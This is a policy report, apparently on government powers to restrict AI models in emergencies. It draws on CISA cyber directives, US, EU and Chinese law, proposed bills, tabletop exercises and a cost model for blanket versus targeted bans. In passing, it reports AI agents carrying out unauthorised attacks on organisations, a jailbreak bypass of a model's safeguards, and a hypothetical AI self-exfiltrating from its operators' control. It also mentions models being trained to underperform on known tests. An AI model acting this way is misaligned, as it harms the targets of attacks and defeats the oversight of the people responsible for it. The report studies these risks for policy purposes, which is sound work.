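| Ivanti devices (2024) | Within about two days | Reset and rebuild the device, update it, and replace its keys and passwords | Agencies had to report to CISA, but there seem to be no public figures |

The Exchange order was the easiest to comply with because a fix was available from the start. The conditions for restoring Orion were much stricter and depended on what each agency found on its own network, so no agency had to wait for the others. If an agency found no sign that the attackers had gone beyond an initial signal, it could rebuild Orion after telling CISA how it had checked. If it found evidence of further intrusion, it had to keep the affected machines disconnected until it had consulted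 CISA.

Agencies could disconnect Orion in a day, but it took months to establish that the danger had gone. Disconnecting it did not remove attackers who had already moved elsewhere in a network, and CISA had evidence that the attackers had also got in by routes unrelated to Orion. GAO found that six of the 23 agencies did not have enough records to determine what had happened on their networks. In April 2021, CISA gave the agencies with evidence of further intrusion until 16 July to finish removing the attackers. By August, eight agencies had reported finishing the first stage of this work, and four of those had completed or planned the later stages, with some departures from CISA's instructions.

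Most of the evidence of compliance also comes from the agencies' own reports, which makes it weaker than it looks. In its later instructions on Ivanti, in *ED 24-01*, CISA told any agency that had missed the deadline for disconnecting to disconnect immediately. This may have been a routine reminder, but it suggests CISA was not certain every agency had complied.

Even a narrow order can hurt defenders. Agencies used Orion to monitor their networks, and they lost it just when they needed to look for intruders, much as cyber defenders lost Mythos 5 in June 2026. CISA accepted this loss because disconnection was the only remedy it knew of on the first day. In later guidance, it told agencies to weigh the remaining risk of using Orion against the benefit.

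A 2025 case shows how much these orders depend on finding the product. In September, CISA told agencies to identify and protect certain Cisco security devices because an advanced attacker was exploiting flaws that persisted even after a restart or upgrade. Agencies therefore could not assume that updated devices were safe, and they could not check devices they had forgotten about. In November, CISA found that some agencies had identified the right devices but mistakenly reported them as repaired when the installed version was still vulnerable.

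### What AI models and agents have in common with these products

CISA could keep its orders narrow because it knew which product was dangerous and agencies could find their copies of it. The agencies also had a way to rebuild the product and written conditions for using it again. The NHS trusts lacked much of this information in 2017. AI companies and their customers have some of it, but they have the least for AI agents.

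**Identifying the product.** The SolarWinds order listed version numbers and the digital fingerprints of malicious files. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file's contents. Officials can name a hosted model just as precisely, as they did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and a downloaded model's weights have a fingerprint too. But even slight further training of an open-weight model changes its fingerprint, while the dangerous ability may remain.

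Investigators had found malicious code in particular versions of Orion, so they knew that other versions didn't contain it. But when one AI model has a dangerous skill, other models may share it, as Anthropic argued in June, so an order that correctly identifies the first model may still leave the skill available in others.

**Listing where a system runs.** Providers and their customers often don't know every product that uses a model, as the June order showed. CISA had the same problem with Orion. It could not see every agency system hosted by outside companies, so it made each agency responsible for listing its own and contacting those companies directly.

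Besides listing its AI models, the hospital would need to know which accounts and passwords each agent can use, what tasks the agent has scheduled and who can stop it. An agent that books appointments may run on one company's computers, use another company's model and keep working through a third company's calendar. Without this information, the hospital's staff would be in the same position as the NHS trusts and would have to either revoke every automated system's access or guess which systems were safe.

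**Keeping a tested backup.** Developers already have checkpoints as backups of models in training, but a backup can contain the same fault as the system it replaces. CISA made agencies label and isolate their backups of the infected Orion versions so that nobody would restore the malicious code by accident. A developer that goes back to a checkpoint has to check that the unwanted behaviour began after the checkpoint was saved, which is harder than looking for a known piece of code.

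Customers who rely on a hosted model need a different kind of backup, either a second model they have already tested with their software or staff who can do the work without a model. Colonial's experience suggests that relying on staff is risky, because a company that automates a job may soon have nobody left who remembers how to do it.

The lack of written conditions for bringing a disconnected system back is the easiest gap to close, because writing them down requires no new technology. Agencies that disconnected their Ivanti devices had a list of steps for restoring them from the first day, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate its conditions after the June order. Some conditions will turn out to be inadequate, as happened within days with Ivanti, but CISA was able to revise the list without disconnecting everything again. Its *Supplemental Direction V2* required agencies that had already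 brought devices back into service to install another update by 12 February.

CISA also wrote the SolarWinds order to last until repairs were complete, with no fixed expiry date. It formally closed the order only in January 2026, along with nine others, according to The Hacker News (2026). Agencies had first been able to bring Orion back five years earlier, so the delay probably did them little harm. An order with neither an expiry date nor conditions for return, like the one in June, could have kept everyone waiting for as long as officials liked.

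The conditions for restoring an AI model would have to differ from those for Orion. The National Security Agency could examine Orion's new version and verify that the malicious code was gone. No tester can verify that a model has no jailbreaks left, so requiring this would amount to a permanent ban. Officials could instead require that the known jailbreak no longer works, that outside testers have spent a set amount of time looking for similar ones, and that the provider can withdraw the model again within an hour if a serious problem emerges.

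## Who can order a restriction, and what plans exist

CISA could make federal agencies disconnect SolarWinds Orion because the law gives it authority over civilian agencies' computers. It has no such authority over an AI company, or over a private hospital that uses the company's model. In June 2026, the Commerce Department had to rely on export law, and members of Congress have since proposed several powers designed for AI. The European Union already has such a power. China has broader emergency powers that officials could use against an AI service.

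### Export-control letters in the United States

The Commerce Department can send an "is informed" letter quickly because the law requires very little of it first. Under the rule that Lutnick used against Anthropic, the department must decide that an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries. It can then require a licence for the item without warning the company, publishing its evidence or setting an end date. The company may apply for the licence, but the department normally has up to 90 days to resolve an application, which made the requirement hardly different from a ban for a model that had been on sale for three days.

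A letter can name any model and cover foreign nationals anywhere in the world, but it cannot forbid a company to serve Americans in the United States. Americans lost access in June only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. Export law is a poor way to stop a dangerous training run, because training a model in the United States is not an export. A letter could at most keep a developer's foreign engineers away from the model, as the June order did.

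A company can appeal within 45 days, but the appeal goes to the under secretary who runs the export bureau, and the restriction normally stays in force while he considers it. The courts offer less protection than usual because Congress exempted export controls from most of the law under which judges review federal agencies. A company would probably have to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Doubt about whether using a hosted model counts as an export would help its case. Commerce withdrew the June order a week after a customer sued, which left a court little time to consider that question.

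### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the June order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the release of powerful models. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), Order 14409 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design a voluntary review. A participating developer submits a model, and the government measures its hacking ability with a classified test. If the NSA designates the model a "covered frontier model", the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer can work with officials to choose those partners.

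The order gives nobody the power to stop a release. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that its text rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Trump called off the signing of a nearly identical draft in May, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks lobbied against it. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days with each model. Since a developer can decline, the order needs no appeal procedure.

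Developers may find it hard to decline the review. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* (2026) suggests that it could become an unofficial requirement for companies with government contracts. If officials found a serious flaw on the twentieth day, they could ask the developer to wait, and the developer would weigh that request knowing what happened to Anthropic. Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) pointed out on 13 October that the administration had still not published the framework. Outsiders therefore could not tell which models it covered.

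There is a reasonable case for keeping the test secret, since developers could train a model to do badly on a published one. That reason does not apply to the rules for choosing trusted partners, which Mondaq notes are missing from the order. The review is also limited in an emergency because a company that wants to publish a dangerous open-weight model, particularly a foreign company, can stay out of it.

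### The European Commission's power over general-purpose models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms build into their products. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

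Before the Commission can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk, it needs an evaluation that raises a "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 is looser about a restriction or withdrawal, requiring only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". It would be strange if the harsher measure needed weaker evidence, and EU courts require all such measures to be proportionate. In practice, the Commission would probably have to explain why a narrower restriction was not enough, which no American official had to do in June.

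A provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts. In an urgent case the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the decision. It can also open a structured dialogue with the provider and accept binding promises instead. If the Commission had sent Anthropic a notice on 12 June under the ordinary timetable, the company would have had until 26 June to respond, by which time its new classifier was almost finished. The urgent procedure could have made the model unavailable as quickly as it actually became.

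The provider can challenge the decision in the EU's General Court within two months, but the restriction stays in force during the challenge unless a judge suspends it. Article 93 sets no end date for it.

The Commission's power applies only within the EU market. A provider could roughly comply by blocking European internet addresses, but an attacker elsewhere could keep using the model against a European hospital. The power is even weaker against open-weight models, because the Commission could only make a developer stop offering the file.

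### China's emergency duties

China plans for AI emergencies under the same framework it uses for floods and epidemics. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Emergency Response Law divides the work into prevention, early warning, response and recovery. In February 2025, a new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers that need widespread monitoring.

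More detailed guidelines for companies that offer generative AI followed in September 2025. They sort incidents into ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with a model, and four levels of severity. They also recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. A hospital's AI supplier that followed them would have a plan for each of the four phases before an incident. The guidelines are only advice, though. Zhang and colleagues judge that China's rules still deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, not with catastrophes.

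In China, the power to restrict a model comes from binding law. Under rules from 2023, a provider must limit or cut off service to a user who breaks the law with its model, and report the case. Authorities can suspend the whole service if the provider commits a serious violation or refuses to correct one. The Cybersecurity Law also lets the State Council, the country's cabinet, approve temporary limits on communications across a region during a major public-security incident.

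The Emergency Response Law requires officials who have a choice of measures to pick the one that does the least damage to people's rights and interests, and to stop once the threat is under control. This is a sensible rule for choosing between a blanket restriction and a targeted one, and American export law has no equivalent. But the rule may not restrain officials in practice. A company can ask a higher authority to reconsider a penalty, or it can sue, but it would be asking a court to second-guess the government during an emergency.

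| Power | Trigger | Possible breadth | Notice | Appeal | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter | An unacceptable risk that an item will reach a forbidden user or use | Any named model, for foreign nationals anywhere | None required | To the head of the export bureau; limited court review | None required |
| Executive Order 14409 | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | One unreleased model, if its developer agrees | Part of the voluntary review | None needed, since the developer can decline | Up to 30 days of government access |
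| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The Commission finds a restriction necessary and appropriate | Any general-purpose model on the EU market | At least ten working days, or none if urgent | General Court, within two months | None set |
| Chinese emergency and AI rules | An emergency, or a serious violation by a provider | From one user to a region's networks | No fixed period | A higher authority, or a lawsuit | When the threat is under control or the violation corrected |

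### Bills before the US Congress

By the end of November 2026, Congress had not created an emergency power over AI models. The closest bill is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Democratic Representative Ted Lieu and Republican Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in July. It would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a company to slow, limit or shut down a model in certain emergencies. A company that defied an order could owe up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

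Congressman Ted Lieu's bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), allows for measures short of a shutdown, including moving an operation that depends on the model to a backup system or to an earlier version of the model. It also mentions the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. A hospital with a backup would benefit from both provisions.

But the bill would not have covered the two incidents that people cite in support of it. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that DHS could act after a loss of control or after unintended conduct that caused a specified amount of harm. Amazon's report on Fable 5 described neither. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) reports that the bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company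 offers to others. The July attack on Hugging Face began in a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

Two other details would make the bill slow or narrow in a crisis. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident to DHS, which is far too long if an AI agent is spreading between networks. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would apply only if an operator had earned at least $500 million from a system in the previous year. Read literally, that would exempt every new model, including Fable 5 on its third day, unless the rules counted income from earlier versions.

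MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill that would restrict models earlier. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review each model and could take 30 more. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model, but they could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline. This exception is a good safeguard against endless reviews, but it could also let a dangerous model through if an understaffed agency runs late.

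The broadest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), the House version would stop developers from training, modifying or newly releasing any system that uses at least 10²⁵ training operations until a new federal department is fully staffed and has written safety rules. The pause has no end date, so a dispute over the department's budget could extend it for years. The bill would also do little in an emergency involving a model already in use.

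Any bill that fails to pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 has to start again. Lieu wants his passed before then. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to bring his back in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Trump can still veto what they pass.

### Four safeguards, and what they would have changed in June

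The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, has proposed rules for future orders against models already in public use. The government would publish its criteria in advance and give its reasons in a written finding. Congress would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the order would lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

**Public criteria** would define which capabilities trigger a review and how serious a flaw must be to count as a national-security matter. If the standard in June had been how much the bypass added to what existing tools could do, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models would have been the central evidence, but officials would have had the better case if the standard had been the power of the underlying model. Either way, Anthropic would have known before the release what could get Fable 5 withdrawn.

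Criteria don't slow a justified order, because agencies write them beforehand. But they could block one if a new danger fits none of the categories, so they need a clause for unforeseen dangers. The Atlantic Council also wants the criteria to set a notice period, which would delay an order. Even one day's notice would have helped Anthropic, which needed only hours for its first comparison, but in a real attack it would give the intruders another day. The EU's approach is better, because officials can skip the notice but must hear the company immediately afterwards.

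The Atlantic Council would require a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before the government could suspend public access. This safeguard is the most likely to have stopped the June order. Officials have never publicly claimed that anyone used Amazon's method to attack a real target, so it is hard to see how they could have signed such a finding. The Atlantic Council is more cautious and says the restriction might still have happened.

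The same wording would block some orders that almost everyone would support. Suppose government testers discover that a model will guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, but nobody has yet used it to do so. Withdrawing the model after the harm begins would be too late, so the finding should also cover harm that is likely to begin soon. Officials could have argued that Fable 5 was likely to cause harm soon, but they would have had to give their reasons in writing, and Anthropic could have responded.

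Who writes the finding affects how quickly a restriction can be ordered. The Atlantic Council wants CAISI to write it, and wants the export bureau to be able to act only on CAISI's written conclusion. CAISI has the right expertise but, as the Atlantic Council concedes, is underfunded and has no confirmed director. Under this proposal, CAISI would have had to repeat Amazon's experiments in an afternoon on 12 June.

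Suppose a finding takes two days, withdrawing the model causes 4 units of harm a day, and a genuine emergency causes 50 (all invented figures). Withdrawing the model at once causes 8 units of harm over the two days. Waiting for the finding leads to 100 units if the emergency is genuine and none if it is not. If one alarm in five is genuine, waiting leads to 20 units of harm on average, so officials should act first. If only one in twenty is genuine, the average is 5 units, and they should wait.

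A law could allow for both cases with a provisional order that requires a signed statement of reasons and expires after three days unless CAISI supports it. Under that rule, the June order would have lapsed on the afternoon of Monday, 15 June, unless CAISI had backed it.

**Notice to Congress.** Under this safeguard, the commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers would have received the evidence by Sunday, 14 June. Members of Congress were still writing to the Commerce Department with questions on 18 June. The safeguard would not delay a justified order, because it applies after the order takes effect. The intelligence committees can also read classified material. But the committees could not have lifted the order. Congress would have had to pass a law to do that, probably over a veto, so the benefit would have been that members could ask awkward questions several days sooner.

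Congress may get more say over chip sales than over models. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the AI OVERWATCH Act, as originally introduced, would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports to China. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to put a version of the bill into the annual defence legislation. It was not yet law. A 30-day wait is workable for chip sales but would make an emergency order useless, so the Atlantic Council asks for notice afterwards.

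**A 30-day expiry** would have ended the 12 June order on 12 July. Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, before that deadline, but the deadline might still have altered the negotiations. Anthropic could have refused terms it disliked and waited two more weeks, whereas the actual order had no end date. A seven-day limit would have had much more effect, because officials would have had to justify the order again on 19 June, when Anthropic's comparison had been public for a week.

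Requiring new evidence to renew a restriction is a mistake, because a jailbreak that still works on the thirtieth day is as dangerous as it was on the first, and there may be nothing new to report. Officials should instead have to show that the danger still exists, using tests run since the last renewal. This rule would also suit a loss of control, where lifting containment early could let a hidden system restart.

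Expiry dates can become a formality. Under American law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents renewed the one Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year for more than four decades. Renewal is a real check only if somebody outside the issuing agency has to agree to it.

### When a safety report can trigger a ban

The Atlantic Council acknowledges that the fear of companies keeping quiet about flaws after the June order also applies to its own plan. If what companies disclose to CAISI can lead to enforcement, they may stop disclosing it, and the testers who are supposed to write the findings would know less.

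It argues that the threshold for a review should not depend on what companies volunteer. The government would then have to find the dangers itself or make companies report them. The American AI Security Act would do some of both, since NSA staff would examine every covered model and developers would have to hand over the results of their own safety tests. Developers would have less reason to keep quiet about dangers if silence could not spare them a review, but they could still avoid running tests whose results they would have to hand over.

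Some jurisdictions already require companies to report incidents, and Zhang and colleagues compare the deadlines. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models gives companies two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for safety incidents. Under the European code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should ease companies' legal concerns about reporting.

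These rules would probably not have produced Amazon's report, because it described a weakness in another company's product and no incident had occurred. Governments will keep depending on volunteers for such findings. Aviation has a partial solution. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, and the regulator generally waives the penalty if the mistake was unintentional and the pilot reported it within ten days.

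The pilots' scheme works because sending a report protects the sender. An AI company fears losing its product more than it fears a fine, and no government can promise to leave a dangerous model online just because the company reported the danger. A government would ease that fear by promising time to fix a reported flaw, and it could also promise to keep the source confidential. Neither promise would have reassured Anthropic in June, because the report came from someone else. Outside researchers may need protection most, since they risk angering a developer and gain little by reporting a flaw.

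### What players lacked in simulated crises

Even a well-designed power is of little use if the people who hold it do not know what to switch off. RAND, an American research organisation, has tested for this problem with tabletop exercises, in which participants play senior officials and talk through an invented crisis.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario that RAND ran with four groups, beginning in spring 2025. The players took the roles of the president's top national-security officials, and each session lasted two hours. The scenario opened after a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles by targeting driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the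 attack, spread around the world and were taking over factories.

All four groups wanted to shut down the systems most at risk and leave the others running, but they could not say which systems those were or whether the government had any means of shutting them down. They asked for a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug but had none, so they used the government's standard list of critical sectors, which is far too broad to guide a targeted shutdown. They also saw that the companies that make and run the machines would have to carry out most of a shutdown, and that some of these companies were abroad.

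The choice of restriction also depended on who was behind the attack. If it was China, the players wanted a forceful response that might include moving military forces. If it was a runaway AI system, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They thought doing both would be very difficult, so they settled on measures that made sense in either case: strengthening defences, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. These measures are a good place to start for an official who has to act before the investigators finish.

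Some players raised practical problems that a law on shutdown powers could easily overlook. In one session, they realised that the AI agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks, so a shutdown order might never arrive or might be forged. In every session, at least some players argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI, so a general halt would need exemptions.

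The machines in this scenario were vehicles, drones and power stations, so the players were not choosing between bans on AI models. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, 11 of them in one session, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. This mix matters little for the finding that no list existed, since an analyst can notice a missing list as well as a minister can, but it matters more for predicting what a real cabinet would do.

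RAND's exercises on an AI-designed virus came closer to addressing the choice between broad and narrow restrictions. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus created with AI and starts a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. The players' recommendations depended partly on whether they thought it more useful to restrict AI models or to pursue the particular people who might misuse them.

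Intelligence agencies can pursue a known group without taking a research tool away from every biologist, but they can't pursue a group they haven't found. Restricting the models works against unknown groups, but only if no open-weight model has the same dangerous ability. Neither approach would stop the virus that had already escaped. Players ranked better surveillance for new diseases as the top capability, and it would be useful whichever approach was better.

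*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using an invented model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer. Halfway through, a rival company released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards.

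The officials lost time arguing about whether they were in a national crisis because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. They could not independently judge how dangerous FlowGPT was, so they had to rely on its developer, which had a strong incentive to understate the danger. They also had no survey of which hospitals, utilities and government systems were most exposed, so they could not decide which to protect first. In the second half, the power to restrict FlowGPT lost most of its value because criminals could use the rival model instead.

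The public investment in FlowGPT caused a further problem that the legal texts barely address. To restrict the model, ministers would have had to admit a mistake and damage a company they had presented as a national asset. This is a reason to give the decision to a body less involved in the investment. The Commission, which has power under the AI Act, is less involved than a national ministry, although a large member state would surely lobby it.

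These exercises are good at exposing missing information and plans. If experienced people ask for a list and nobody can produce one, the gap is real, and England's health service had the same gap during WannaCry. The exercises cannot show what a restriction would do. RAND's designers decided in advance how each crisis would get worse, so no player could learn whether an earlier shutdown would have prevented it. The players also knew that no real patient would lose care if they disconnected a hospital. RAND changed the robot scenario slightly between sessions, so differences between the groups are hard to interpret.

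A request for a new capability likewise doesn't show that it would work. Players in the robot scenario wanted off switches in machines across the country, but some doubted that a switch would still work in a machine the attackers controlled. RAND plans to give future players some of the tools earlier ones asked for, which will show whether people find them useful in a discussion. Testing whether they work would require a practical drill, in which a provider cuts off a set of test accounts or moves a hospital to its backup model while somebody times it.

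## Weighing a blanket restriction against a targeted one

Even with clear legal powers and a good list of systems, officials would have to decide how much to switch off. The right amount can change within days, because attackers who lose access to one model start looking for another.

### A simple comparison

Suppose criminals are using a hosted model to break into hospitals. Officials can withdraw the model from everyone (the blanket measure) or close the accounts that look suspicious (the targeted measure). The choice depends on five quantities:

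- **H** is the harm that misuse of the model would do each day without any restriction.
- **b** is the share of harmful use that the blanket measure blocks.
- **n** is the share that the targeted, narrower measure blocks.
- **s** is the share of blocked harmful use that moves to equally capable substitutes, such as another company's model.
- **K** is the extra daily collateral cost of the blanket measure, including the work that defenders can no longer do.

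The blanket measure prevents Hb(1 − s) of harm a day, because the share s carries on elsewhere. The targeted measure prevents Hn(1 − s). The blanket measure is therefore better when:

H(b − n)(1 − s) > K

With the invented values H = 100, b = 0.95, n = 0.70 and K = 15, the blanket measure blocks 25 more units of harmful use a day than the targeted one. If a fifth of that use moves elsewhere (s = 0.2), the extra benefit is 20 units, which is more than the burden of 15 (K). At s = 0.6, the extra benefit falls to 10. It equals the burden at s = 0.4.

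Now suppose that s starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.05 a day as attackers find substitutes. This rate is invented too.

| Day | s | Extra benefit | Benefit minus cost | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 17.5 + 1.25 = 18.75 | 3.75 | 8.75 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 17.5 | 2.5 | 11.25 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 16.25 | 1.25 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 15 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 13.75 | −1.25 | 11.25 |
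| 9 | 0.60 | 10 | −5 | 0 |

The blanket measure stops being worthwhile after four days. Officials who then switch to the targeted measure, closing suspicious accounts, end up 12.5 units better off than if they had used it from the start. If they keep the blanket measure for nine days, they lose that entire gain.

The relevant value of s is for attackers whom only the blanket measure would stop. These attackers have already avoided looking suspicious, so they are probably more skilled than average and may switch faster.

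In June, Anthropic and the government in effect disagreed about s. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, sided with Anthropic. His *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* cites British government tests in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in three. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, but they suggest that an attacker who lost access to one could have managed with the other. The evidence is weaker for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were newer. Krikorian also calls two Chinese models released around the time of the ban comparable, though he concedes that parity is unproven. "Comparable" is too strong, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking by several months.

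Krikorian's figures are more useful for estimating K. With early access to Mythos Preview, the team behind the Firefox browser fixed 271 bugs in one release. By late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and the projects had patched 97 of them. Krikorian argues that defenders most lack the capacity to sort and repair flaws. That weakens his case against a short ban, because programmers with about 1,500 known flaws to repair had enough work in June without a model finding more. The ban did more harm to teams that used the models to check or write repairs.

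K can also fall during a ban, since harmless users look for substitutes too. But it will usually fall more slowly than the blanket measure's benefit, because a hospital has to test a replacement and check its contracts before switching, while a criminal can switch in an afternoon. If K and the benefit fell at the same rate, a blanket measure that was worthwhile at first would stay worthwhile.

### What the formula leaves out

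Officials do not know any of the five values on the first day, and H is probably the hardest to estimate. With the other starting values unchanged, the blanket measure is worthwhile only if H is above 75, and early evidence can be badly misleading about whether it is. In July, the public knew of one organisation that OpenAI's agents had attacked, Hugging Face. The Straits Times reports that by late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Much of that activity may have been minor, but nobody could have counted the cases in July.

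The formula also counts blocked harm as prevented, but some attackers will wait for the model to return. In that case the ban only gains time, as a leaky border closure does, and its benefit depends on what defenders repair in the meantime.

Some losses from a ban occur once but last after it ends, so a daily figure like K does not capture them. In the example, a lasting loss of more than 12.5 units would make even a perfectly timed four-day ban a mistake.

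Reduced reporting is one such drawback. The June order added to researchers' long-standing reasons to keep quiet. The Federation of American Scientists points out that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited safety research, which exposed researchers to account bans and legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection.

Security experts in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) warn that developers who fear punishment may also remove skills from their models that defenders rely on. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who organised the open letter against the ban, said the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research". Katie Moussouris, who had read Amazon's report, said any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

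Moussouris was partly right, since Fable 5's new classifier blocks more harmless programming work. Stamos's fear looks exaggerated so far. Anthropic has since given a larger number of vetted defenders access to less restricted versions of its models, though other developers may have withheld something without saying so.

Damage to trust is even harder to measure. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "baffling". The administration had been loosening controls on advanced chips for China while cutting off close allies, many of which were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. In *The Once And Future Fable #2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted permanent damage to trust in American AI and to the country's alliances. He wrote within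 days of the order, too early to observe lasting damage. The damage could be large if allies spend the next few years building their own models.

### The case for acting broadly first

The example's n of 0.70 is realistic only if officials already know a lot about the attackers. On the first day of a real emergency, they may not know which accounts are responsible, or even whether the attackers are customers. If they can identify only a tenth of the harmful use, n is 0.1 and the blanket measure's extra benefit rises from 20 units a day to 68. Investigators need time to learn more, and the attack continues in the meantime.

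Officials can also be right to act on an alarm that is probably false. Suppose that nine alarms in ten concern a minor problem that would do 10 units of harm a day, and the tenth concerns a disaster that would do 1,000, for an average of 109. With the original values of b, n and s, the blanket measure would prevent about 22 extra units of harm a day on average and cause 15. It is therefore worthwhile on average, even though it causes more harm than it prevents in nine cases out of ten.

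The argument for acting early is stronger when the harm is irreversible. A company can restore access to a hosted model in a day, but it cannot recall instructions for making a virus once somebody has them. If officials wait for better information and turn out to be wrong, that information will not help them undo the damage.

OpenAI followed this reasoning in August. It said that early tests of Astra were strong enough that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time", according to a news report that the Office of Rep. Lieu reposted. The company tightened its controls without waiting for proof. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later told reporters that OpenAI wanted to be "extremely confident" that it understood what its models could do, according to Fortune (2026).

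Barnett and colleagues argue that governments may need to shut down dangerous systems rapidly, for example by closing a data centre where criminals are running a large cyberattack. But they also want any halt to be reversible once safety is assured, and they say targeted oversight now could make more intrusive measures unnecessary later. Their support for broad emergency powers is therefore compatible with using those powers rarely.

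Speed matters most if an AI system is trying to escape its operators. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which a capable system has broken free but still depends on computers that people can find. After that, it may have copies in too many places to contain. His plan for such systems starts with monitoring and isolating particular machines, and moves to broader measures only as higher authorities approve them. If each approval takes hours, the window could close before officials reach the step that would have worked, so they would need permission to skip steps.

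None of this justifies every broad measure. Gruetzemacher reserves the shutdown of power and industry for threats that officials have verified with extremely high confidence, because the shutdown itself could cut off food, water and medical care. He admits that officials may be unlikely to reach such confidence quickly. Deaths caused by a shutdown are also irreversible, so the argument from irreversibility counts against a shutdown as well as for one. The argument is convincing for restricting a single hosted model that customers can replace, but much weaker for restricting an entire region's data centres.

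### Lasting bans and false alarms

An official who orders a shutdown now and plans to sort out the details later may never do so. The Atlantic Council comes closest to this objection in its criticism of the June order, warning that American developers' flagship products can be suspended with little notice until Congress acts. The order lasted only 18 days, but Anthropic's promises and the threat of a new order remained after it ended. Krikorian has a related worry, that the government has acquired a new power with no rules for using it.

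Still, temporary bans do not always persist. Canada kept its ban on flights from India for 157 days, long after most of the benefit had gone, but lifted its Omicron restrictions after 22 days. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. One likely reason for the difference is whether the people who impose a restriction are harmed by it. OpenAI lost research time during its pause, so it had a strong incentive to end it. The officials who ordered Fable 5 offline lost nothing themselves when a software company's tools stopped working. An expiry date partly makes up for that missing incentive.

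The other objection is that a false alarm makes people less likely to act on the next one. Evidence for this comes from weather forecasting. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. Gruetzemacher warns against automatic triggers for the broadest shutdowns for a different reason, which is that a false positive could do severe immediate damage.

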